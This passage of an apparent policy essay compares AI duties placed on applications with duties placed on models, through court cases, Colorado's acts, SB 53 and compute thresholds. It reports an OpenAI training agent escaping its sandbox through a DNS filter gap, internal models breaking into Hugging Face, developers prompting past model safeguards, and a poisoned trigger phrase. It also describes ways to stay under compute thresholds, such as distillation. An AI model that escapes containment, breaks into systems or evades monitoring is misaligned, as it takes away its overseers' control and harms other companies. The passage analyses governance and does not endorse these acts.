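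The two accounts are compatible, because a model that is able to write explicit text may still refuse to do so until it gets a certain kind of prompt. The best evidence would come from comparing the same model's answers with and without the developers' prompts. The influence of the prompts became one of the main issues on appeal. After a hearing in January 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned to consider whether experts should explain the technology, and it held a second hearing in May.

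The appeal court's final judgment on 3 December 2026 changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials but left both sentences as they were, according to the Beijing News reporter 刘 (2026) in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. Police had detained one defendant for producing obscene materials, but prosecutors eventually charged only dissemination. This difference corresponds roughly to the argument about the model, because someone who only disseminates a text passes on what another source has written. By keeping production in the conviction, the appeal court seems to have rejected the idea that the developers merely passed on the model's output.

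The prosecution targeted the application. The people convicted were the app's developer and operator, China Daily reported. The case did not change the overseas model, and other developers could still write prompts to get past a model's restrictions.

Before the appeal judgment, a court in Yuyao, in eastern China, had convicted six people who broke a model's safeguards to sell obscene pictures and chats. The judge explained that a generative model normally has content filters and is not in itself a criminal tool, according to the Legal Daily (法治日报), *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). Users chose the characters and typed the requests, but the court held that the defendants had real control over the output because they had built the framework in which users did so. This reasoning works well when an application's developer has broken a model's safeguards. It would be less convincing if the model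 had come with none, since its provider would then have contributed much more to the result.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and objected, among other things, that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data to train the models behind ChatGPT.

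That objection concerned the model, but the ban and the conditions for lifting it applied to the service. OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give people in the EU a form for refusing the use of their data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. OpenAI resumed the service in April with the same trained model. A refusal can keep someone's data out of future training, but it does not remove what a model has already learned. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI never said publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training.

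OpenAI provided both the model and the system, so the Garante could bring both complaints to one company. If it had brought them to a business like the triage firm, that business could have shut down its product but could not have changed the training data.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, neither of which would have changed the model. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started. Other violations concerned the service, including the failure to report the breach to the Garante and the lack of age checks.

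The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU establishment in one member state deals mainly with that state's authority on cross-border matters. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU establishment on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened its penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed by that date. The judge held that the Garante should have transferred the unfinished case to Ireland, partly because its approach would have made a court examine the violations before knowing which authority was competent.

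The judge decided the appeal on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. The legal scholars Christakis and Monga stress this point in comments reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Three years after the ban, the service had clearer notices and an opt-out form, but no court had ruled on the complaint about the model.

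### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, runs a search engine for faces. It collects photographs from public websites, and its model turns each face into a facial vector, a list of numbers describing the face's geometry. When a customer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software returns matching photographs with links to their source pages. By March 2025 Clearview's database held more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review.

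The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under an Illinois law that protects biometric information such as face scans. They settled in May 2022, and Clearview admitted no liability. The settlement bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with that law. It also required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out and barred it from giving anyone in Illinois access to the database for five years.

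The settlement restricted the database, which is part of the system by Sun and colleagues' test, but not the model. Clearview could still sell the facial recognition algorithm without the database to companies and to public bodies outside Illinois. Government agencies elsewhere in the United States could still search the database.

Separating the algorithm from the database made sense as protection for people already in the database, since an algorithm without stored faces can't identify anyone. But a buyer could collect photographs, run them through the algorithm and build a new database. If Clearview trained the algorithm on photographs it had no right to use, the settlement also let it keep the benefit. Sun and colleagues treat disputes about training data as disputes about the model, so this complaint would be about the algorithm, which the settlement left alone.

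Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia took a broader view, concluding that the facial vectors are themselves biometric data linked to identifiable people. European regulators objected to the whole process, from collecting the photographs to storing the vectors. Enforcing this has been difficult. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*, in 2025 Clearview still had not paid the €20 million fine Italy imposed in 2022 and still had Italians' data on its servers, despite orders to delete it.

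Clearview's settlement of a separate set of American class actions restricted neither its database nor its algorithm. Class members would have received the value of a 23% stake in the company if it was sold or went public, or possibly a share of its revenue instead. A group of states objected that the deal would not stop Clearview from using people's biometric information (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025).

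The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit set aside the approval of this settlement on procedural grounds on 13 July 2026 (*In re*, 2026). Illinois residents would have received ten times as much as people in most other states, and nobody had separately represented the people due to receive less when the parties divided the money. The judges rejected the argument that a fair settlement had to restrict Clearview's business, partly because the ACLU settlement already did so. A new settlement could therefore pay the class more evenly and still leave the database and the algorithm as they are.

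## What is gained and missed when duties attach to the application?

A law that regulates what a product is used for doesn't have to settle most questions about where the model ends and the application begins. If a recruitment tool marks down older applicants, the retail chain using it and the firm that sold it have to deal with the problem, whether the fault lies in the model's weights, the system prompt or the interface. But those two companies may be unable to find the fault, let alone repair it.

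### The case for regulating uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that regulators should normally choose their targets by what AI does and its consequences. Older AI tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants all helped someone make a decision about a person, so they raised similar worries about fairness and transparency. A general-purpose model can also write a children's story that is unsuitable for children, a legal document that cites nonexistent cases, or code that contains security holes. A single rule for all these uses can target little except technical properties such as model size and training compute, and the paper calls such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

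Testing is also easier once the use is known. Someone testing the recruitment tool knows to feed it CVs and check who gets an interview, and a second tester can repeat the work. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and a customer's prompts or further training can change how it performs. Testing the model alone also cannot show whether recruiters look past the first page of results.

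Existing regulators know their own fields. An employment regulator, for example, already knows how discrimination in hiring works and which records to ask for. Copyright, defamation and biological security each have their own law and experts, and the paper warns that one framework for AI could push those experts aside.

Rules about uses also continue to apply when the technique changes. A duty to check a CV-ranking tool for bias applies whether the tool uses a language model, an older statistical method or whatever comes next. As an example of a rule that failed to do this, the paper cites EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random changes in a plant's genes. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones they replaced.

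Finally, a university can train a general-purpose model without having to file paperwork about uses it has not thought of. The rules apply to research only when someone starts using the results to make decisions.

One of the paper's four authors works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft would benefit if duties moved downstream. However, the paper says model providers should keep some responsibility because they control the systems they release and there are so few of them.

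### Engler's proposal and Newsom's veto

Before ChatGPT's release, Engler (2022) objected in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* to the Council of the European Union's plan to put requirements on general-purpose models. Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a developer can improve its model but can't guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased in another company's product, or settle whether that product should exist. The requirements would also burden models used only for trivial purposes such as fashion tips. Engler wanted the company that decides to build the product to carry all the duties, on condition that it received the model.

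Two years later, the argument helped to defeat California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

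Newsom also argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the most expensive ones could give the public false confidence. This is a good objection to a threshold based on cost or compute, but it doesn't support regulating uses instead. A small model that was good at designing toxins would be dangerous before any hospital or employer used it. Newsom seems to have accepted part of this, since he also wrote in the message that California can't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

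### What Colorado asked for in 2024

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, attached duties to the application. It covered any AI system, regardless of the model's size, that made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. These decisions significantly affected someone's access to education, jobs, loans, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or their cost or terms.

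The firm that sells the recruitment tool would have been the developer. It would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination arising from the tool's intended and contracted uses. It would also have had to give customers documentation on training data, known limitations and tests for bias. If it discovered that the tool had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and every known customer.

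The chain of shops, as the deployer, would have owed its own duty of care. It would have needed a risk-management programme and a new impact assessment every year. It would have had to tell applicants about the tool before the decision. If the tool contributed to a rejection, the chain would have had to give the applicant the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, heard by a person where technically feasible.

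The act did not regulate research and development before a system reached the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. It also deferred to existing regulators. For example, it treated insurers that already followed the state's insurance rules on algorithms as compliant.

### What became of it

None of this took effect. The legislature moved the start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June. Attempts to change the act's contents failed in both the regular and special sessions of 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act, and LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice intervened. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April with a temporary restraining order (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back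 AI Law*, 2026).

On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law. The bill had passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to criticism by the federal government and the governor that the law was too broad.

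The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still attaches duties to uses, but it mostly requires companies to tell people things.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Most deployers | None |
| Developer's information goes to | Deployers and other developers | Deployers |
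| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons | Description of the tool's role, within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |

The new act would largely not apply to the triage assistant. Most of its provisions exempt Colorado health-care providers subject to HIPAA (the federal health-privacy law) and firms providing services to them. The main exception is employment decisions, which remain covered. The hospital would owe patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, though it could still face a claim under the state's discrimination laws. Deferring to sector rules makes sense only if those rules cover the risk. HIPAA protects medical records but does not require anyone to check that software puts emergency patients in the right order.

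A law about uses can apply to every employer, lender and landlord in a state, so it needs many more inspections than a law about a few model providers. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. Until 2030, companies that haven't broken the rules knowingly or repeatedly get 60 days to fix a violation, if the attorney general thinks that is possible.

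The department published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In its comments for the hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted the department's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and asked for either a delay of at least a year or a binding version of that promise (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as 1 January 2027 (2026, *A view from DC*). Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it (2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*), and the case was continuing in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

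We therefore can't yet learn from Colorado whether use-based duties reduce discrimination, because nobody has had to carry them out. Colorado's experience does weaken the idea that such duties are the politically easy option. They fall on many ordinary businesses, which objected much as the AI developers did.

### When the fault is in the weights

Suppose the recruitment firm notices that its tool gives lower scores to CVs that mention a career break. The firm can rewrite the tool's instructions and test again, but it can't trace the problem to the model's training or change the weights, because it only rents access to the model.

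To address this situation, Engler would require any developer that sells a model for high-risk uses to give the buyer the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. With its own copy, the buyer could use other AI models to search for weaknesses, cut away parts of the model or alter it in almost any way. Rented access allows fine-tuning at most, and it makes thorough routine testing expensive because providers charge by the amount of data.

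This would give the firm access but not expertise. A company with a dozen engineers may get no further with a copy of the model's weights than it did through an API. Each copy could also be stolen, and the provider can no longer fix every customer's version at once. A provider that wanted to keep its weights secret would have a strong reason to forbid hiring and medical uses in its terms, regardless of what its customers then did. Firms that need a copy can choose an openly released model without any new law.

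A milder remedy is to make companies pass on information. Colorado's new act requires developers to tell deployers a tool's known limitations and, as far as they know them, the categories of its training data. They must also tell a deployer if they withhold information it needs to comply. But only developers have these duties, and only to deployers. A company that supplies a component counts as a developer only if it intended or marketed the component for such a tool, and not if another company built it in without the supplier's actual knowledge. So a model provider that sells only general access probably has no duty to inform the recruitment firm, and the firm can tell the shops only what it has found out for itself.

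Supporters can answer that the firm should get the information by contract, and large customers probably can. A hospital group buying for forty sites could refuse any product without test results, and the seller would then have to press the model provider for them. A small firm that rents the same model as thousands of others has much less bargaining power. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* itself describes the market power of the few upstream providers as immense.

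### The same flaw in many products

Suppose a model misreads a drug abbreviation in one out of every 5,000 triage notes. A hospital that sees 200 emergency patients a day would see the error about once every 25 days, and its staff might reasonably blame a tired nurse. Across 300 such hospitals, the model would make 12 errors a day. If each deployer monitors only its own results, it may take a long time for anyone to notice the pattern, although the model provider could perhaps correct the error once for everyone.

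A flaw in a model can affect the institutions that use it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that speech recognition performs consistently worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If courts use such software for transcripts, its errors become part of the official record. This evidence doesn't measure how often one flaw recurs across many companies' products.

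Raman and colleagues want providers to study how choices made in training affect fairness in a particular use and to disclose whom they supply, while deployers test their own systems and report on their users. In the abbreviation example, once one hospital noticed the error, investigators could use the provider's customer list to find the others. Raman and colleagues do not conclude that the law should require providers to make their models fair, because researchers still know little about the effects of training choices, and they doubt that curating the training data would guarantee fairness.

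Another reply is that courts can make the model provider pay. In the United States, a company that supplies a part is liable for harm from the finished product if the part was defective, if building it in made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in building it in. This works well for a faulty valve, but *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out that a court can't separate a fine-tuned model from the original as easily. Working out whose change caused the harm would make lawsuits longer and more expensive, which deters the claimants who are supposed to hold the provider to account.

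### Assistants without a single purpose

A recipe chatbot becomes a hiring tool when a shop manager pastes in twenty CVs and asks for the best five. A use-based law can cover this by treating the manager's employer as the deployer. The duties then fall on a company that may not know what its manager did, while the chatbot's maker never intended to sell a hiring tool.

Duties are harder to attach to the application when no organisation is using it. Someone at home might ask a chatbot about chest pain, get a reassuring answer and go to bed. Nobody has decided whether to admit or refuse a patient, so a law about consequential decisions has little to apply to.

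Supporters of application-level duties can reply that conversation is itself a use that lawmakers can regulate. Colorado did so in 2026 with a separate act on conversational AI services, and the attorney general is drafting rules for both acts together. This is a sensible repair, but each such addition ties the law less closely to particular purposes. A rule for every product that answers any question comes close to regulating general-purpose AI.

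### Dangers that need no product

Engler conceded that putting duties on commercial users does nothing about what the article calls proliferation harms, in which people use a model for fake pornography, harassment or disinformation without selling anything. Moving copies of models to more companies would probably make these harms slightly worse. Engler proposed tackling them elsewhere, for example through content moderation on social media, arguing that no rule for models could prevent them. That was too pessimistic, because a safeguard can make misuse harder without making it impossible. Some risks also come from models that a company has not released, and a law that applies only once there is an application can't address them.

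*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* accepts technical rules as a last resort, on three conditions. Rules about uses must be impractical for the risk in question, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits must outweigh its costs. The paper says catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, might qualify. It also suggests requiring image generators to have filters against sexual images of real people.

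For other dangers, the paper recommends looking at each step from a harmful idea to the harm itself. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills as well as information. Governments can screen orders for dangerous materials and license the researchers who handle them, whichever model the person used. This is convincing as long as laboratory work remains difficult, but the paper warns that AI could also find routes to a weapon that use uncontrolled materials. The approach helps less with malware or fake pornography, where the model's output is most of what the wrongdoer needs.

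### Three ways out for firms

A company can avoid use-based duties by disclaiming sensitive uses. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a disclaimer in the terms of use did not exempt a chat tool that was in fact a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly changed the test in 2026, and a tool that answers people's questions is now exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids that use.

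"Nobody" seems to include the customer, so the manager with twenty CVs probably brings the chatbot back within the act. But the developer has to provide information only about uses for which someone marketed, configured or licensed the tool. The shops would then have a deployer's duties, while the chatbot company would probably have none. The Colorado exemption shows that a legislature will write a disclaimer into law. No one can have relied on this exemption before January, and it is still only a prediction that companies will publish a ban and then ignore breaches of it. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals with some disclaimers by treating a customer that changes a system's purpose as its provider.

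The recruitment firm could also call its tool advisory. Colorado's new act does not cover AI that only summarises or organises information for a person to review, if it produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The firm could replace its scores with three-sentence summaries and leave the ranking to the recruiter, but a summary that begins "limited relevant experience" might have the same effect as a low score. The attorney general's draft rules contain a presumption about when a tool has materially influenced a decision, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked for a narrower one. Businesses are therefore already arguing over this boundary, but that is not evidence that any of them has relabelled a product to avoid the act.

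A company can also leave the regulated step to its customer, for example by selling software that ranks any kind of document. Under the 2026 act, a developer is liable for discrimination only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. A contract normally can't make one company cover another's liability for that other company's discriminatory acts, but the act lifts this ban for a developer whose customer used the tool in an unintended way. A developer that doesn't specify what its product is for is therefore better protected than one that openly sells a hiring tool. It is again only a prediction that AI companies will leave the regulated step to customers. Limelight did leave one step of a patented method to its customers, but in a different industry and under a different rule.

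Supporters' best reply is that the customer stays liable. The chain of shops is still liable for discrimination if it hires with a general ranking tool, so it has a reason to pay more for one whose maker has tested it on CVs and will say so in the contract. That incentive depends on applicants finding out that software ranked them. Colorado requires the chain to tell them, but a company that doesn't realise its managers are using a chatbot will not send the notice.

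## What is gained and missed when duties attach to the model?

A chatbot's developer may not know that a shop manager is using it to sort CVs, but the developer knows how it trained the model and can change the model for every customer. Duties on models make use of this knowledge and control. They do less about dangers that depend on how customers use the model. Training compute, the usual basis for choosing which models to regulate, is also becoming a less reliable guide.

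### The case for regulating models

Very few companies build the most capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten and the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator with thirty staff could get to know all of these companies well, but it could not visit every employer, lender and hospital that uses their models.

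Correcting the model also helps more people than correcting one product. With the misread drug abbreviation, the provider could compare complaints from all the hospitals and retrain the model once for all of them.

Placing duties on a few providers may also leave everyone else with fewer. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on someone's access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on a social network, because the network's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, and the employer would have had to hope that a judge would reject this requirement as absurd.

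The provider also has information that nobody downstream can get. Suppose someone plants on public websites text that teaches a model to suggest low urgency whenever a note contains a certain rare phrase. The triage firm could test its assistant on 10,000 ordinary notes without using the phrase. The provider can at least search its training data, although it may not know what to look for.

Finally, a model can be dangerous before anyone has built a product on it. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will probably be unable to detect this and may themselves be deceived, so it makes little sense to hold them responsible for preventing it.

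### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an AI agent on a task that involved searching the web. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. It used the gap to reach the live internet and a public chatbot service.

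OpenAI stopped the training run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. In its safety case, its argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's new precautions. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

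The agent got out before anyone had offered it for any purpose. It had no deployer who could notice a problem, and it was not being used to decide on a job or a loan, so a law regulating uses would not have applied. Only OpenAI could examine the run and stop it.

The reports of this incident describe no damage, so it is better evidence of how early a risk can appear than of how serious the risk is. In a worse incident in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI halted development after that incident too. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

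These pauses are limited evidence for opponents of regulation who might argue that companies already deal with such risks themselves, because OpenAI had been wrong about its own safeguards and outsiders depended on the company to tell them so. A stronger objection to attaching duties to the model is that the fault in September was in a network filter, which is not part of the model. A law that required only tests of what models can do would have missed the fault, while a duty to contain a model during training would have covered it. But that duty applies to how a company runs its computers rather than to the model itself.

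### What model-level duties miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's safety depends on the systems and procedures around it, so no model is safe in itself. After a provider tests a model, users find new ways past its safeguards, and a web page may contain hidden instructions for any agent that reads it.

A good test result can also be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a particular use. If a model answers 92% of medical exam questions correctly, we don't know how well it handles a nurse's abbreviated notes. This objection is much weaker for malware, because testing whether a model will write working malware comes close to measuring the danger itself.

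Legislators could attach duties to dangerous abilities themselves instead of using compute as a stand-in. In a policy statement, OpenAI calls for national rules that are mandatory and "capability-based". Testing for these abilities would have to be compulsory, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for them. Legislators would then need some other way to decide who must run the tests.

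Model-level duties also burden people whose uses are harmless. The developer of a recipe chatbot has to help pay for tests on biological weapons, and if testing delays a model by two months, the developer waits too. How much this matters depends mainly on the model provider's size. If the duties cost $10 million a year, a provider with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and its customers would hardly notice. A provider with $40 million in revenue would spend 25%, which might keep it from training the model at all. This is a good reason to exempt small providers but not large ones.

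The hardest objection to answer is that a provider cannot correct or recall model weights once it has published them. Anyone with a copy can also try to remove its safeguards through further training. The provider can offer a better version, but people may keep using the old one, so the argument that one company can fix a flaw for everyone fails for these models.

Duties before publication therefore become more valuable, because the provider has only one chance to get the release right. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, takes limited account of this. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, and the developer must publish a report on the model by then. The law has no procedure for getting the weights back, and a workable one is hard to imagine.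 The EU Act even exempts many openly released models from some of its duties.

### Ways under a compute threshold

The EU's extra duties for systemic-risk models normally begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the duties in California and New York begin at 10^26. Caputo (2025) explains that training compute once suited regulators because they could track which companies were gathering enough hardware for a very large initial training run and predict roughly how capable the resulting model would be. But Caputo sees increasing evidence that progress through larger initial training runs is coming to an end.

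A developer can end up below a threshold without trying to avoid the law. Most of the methods described here also make a model cheaper or better, so it would be hard to prove that a developer chose one to avoid the law.

The most obvious way to avoid the duties is to stop training just below the compute threshold. A developer could also count compute in ways that lower its official total. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved version, and the developer must decide whether to count the repeated work, as well as experiments that used a lot of compute but improved nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in another. They predict that companies will exploit this, but give no example of one that has.

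EU law partly covers this method, because the Commission can still designate such a model. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Commission may consider the model's benchmark results when deciding. SB 53 does not give any official a similar power over individual models. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

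**Distillation**, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can take a developer much further below the threshold. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

> 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer uses this model to write 2 trillion tokens of text, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. It then trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on the text:

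> writing the text: 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
>
> training the new model: 6 × 20 billion × 2 trillion = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The total for the new model is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, even after including the compute used to generate the synthetic data, as the Act's recitals require. The recitals do not mention including the compute used to train the larger model. The Commission could still designate the new model, but it would first have to notice how capable the model was.

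An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, on the State Senate website, also defined any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The amended act dropped this clause, and SB 53 has no equivalent. The clause was too broad because it would have covered even a weak model that could only sort email, provided it was distilled from a frontier model. A better version would have added a test of what the smaller model could do.

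Small models can be very capable, regardless of how their developers train them. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the company's full-size o1 model in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o3-mini probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, although outsiders don't know the figure.

A developer can also **use more compute when the model runs**. Models such as o1 work through a problem before answering, and they usually do better with more time. If a model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, the answer takes roughly a hundred times as much compute, but the model's training compute stays the same. By mid-2025 almost every leading AI company had adopted this approach.

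The thresholds in all three places ignore compute that customers use in this way. They do count the training that teaches a model to reason, and SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning by name. Observers in 2025 thought this later training took 10% to 20% of a model's total compute and expected the share to grow. The Commission could designate a model because it performs well when given a long time to think, but it would have to decide how much time to allow in the test.

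Another method is to **combine several smaller models**. Twenty specialised models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would have used a total of 1.8 × 10^26. That total is above all the thresholds, but no single model would reach even the EU's, and none of these laws adds up compute across models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the danger may come from the combination. A skilled agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons could get it from a much weaker model.

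In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system made of several cooperating agents. The system shows that combining agents is practical, but not that anyone does it to avoid a regulatory threshold. The EU's rules for high-risk systems could apply to the combined product if, for instance, someone used it to screen job applicants, but they would not apply to a general assistant just because it was powerful.

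Developers can also train another company's model further, which raises the separate question of when they become its provider.

### Models that never leave the company

A company can also keep a model for its own use, which might include trading on financial markets or helping to build the next model. Andrš regards AI research as especially important here, because AI companies say their systems are already heavily involved in it and those systems may one day create new versions of themselves without human help.

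The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend largely on whether a provider has placed the model on the market. The Commission counts internal use as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to check every answer from its public chatbot would probably meet this test, while one that used it to write the staff newsletter would not.

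A model that writes code for its successor is a harder case. The company's future products depend on the work, but its present service would run just as well without it. If "essential" refers only to present services, the Act might not cover the use that worries Andrš most. A model that escapes, as one did in July, and breaks into another company's computers may well affect people's rights, but its developer could say that it had never used the model for that purpose.

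*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the Act's scope that would include internal models and systems. The Act's text offers some support for this, because it covers putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for one's own use, as well as placing it on the market. But "putting into service" applies to systems, so a company might fall under the rules for systems without having a model provider's duties. Those rules may require very little for a system that only helps researchers.

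Pistillo also examines the objections to these readings, particularly the Act's exception for models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. An AI company could argue that its research models fit this exception exactly. The word "solely" should exclude a model that also writes code for commercial products, but the company would know much more than the regulator about how its staff used the model.

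California deals with internal use more directly by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use themselves. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's amended law has similar duties. These rules still apply only above the compute threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with such laws, depends on the legal compute thresholds and covers internal models only in some cases. The company's separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds.

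Even so, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the September incident as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Finding a gap in a network filter does not obviously meet that description. So California could require regular reports on internal risks and still not be told about one of the year's clearest warnings.

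### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose attaching duties to companies that develop advanced AI, regardless of what they call their models or where they use them. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. After writing the proposal, Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

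One argument for regulating AI companies is that they resemble banks. American law regulates each new drug separately because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so the law also regulates the bank. An AI company likewise keeps changing its models, and a failure in its security can affect all of them.

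This approach covers dangers that tests of a model would miss. A foreign government might steal a new training method and build a powerful model of its own. An employee might sabotage the software that monitors other models, or a company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such things. The broken network filter in September is the same kind of problem.

Regulating companies rather than models also avoids arguments about when a changed model becomes a new one. A law that requires a safety report for every new model must specify whether a small adjustment to the weights makes a model new. A law about companies can instead require regular reports on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models a company is training, storing or using. It can also require a report whenever the company makes a decision likely to increase capability greatly, whether or not the company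 calls the result a new model.

A spending threshold is harder to avoid by the methods already described. A company that spends $3 billion a year still spends that much if it distils its best model or keeps it in-house. It could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. The split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

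The threshold misses small companies with dangerous models. A company that spends $50 million distilling a competitor's model falls far below it, however capable the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest society may have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they expect the most advanced companies to need their own rules anyway. That seems right. Spending is a good way to decide which companies to watch first, but it doesn't show that the rest are harmless, and the gap will grow as capable models become cheaper to make.

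The duties a law sets for the companies it covers can range from publishing their safety practices to accepting constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants. The paper does not choose between these, partly because its two authors may disagree with each other.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

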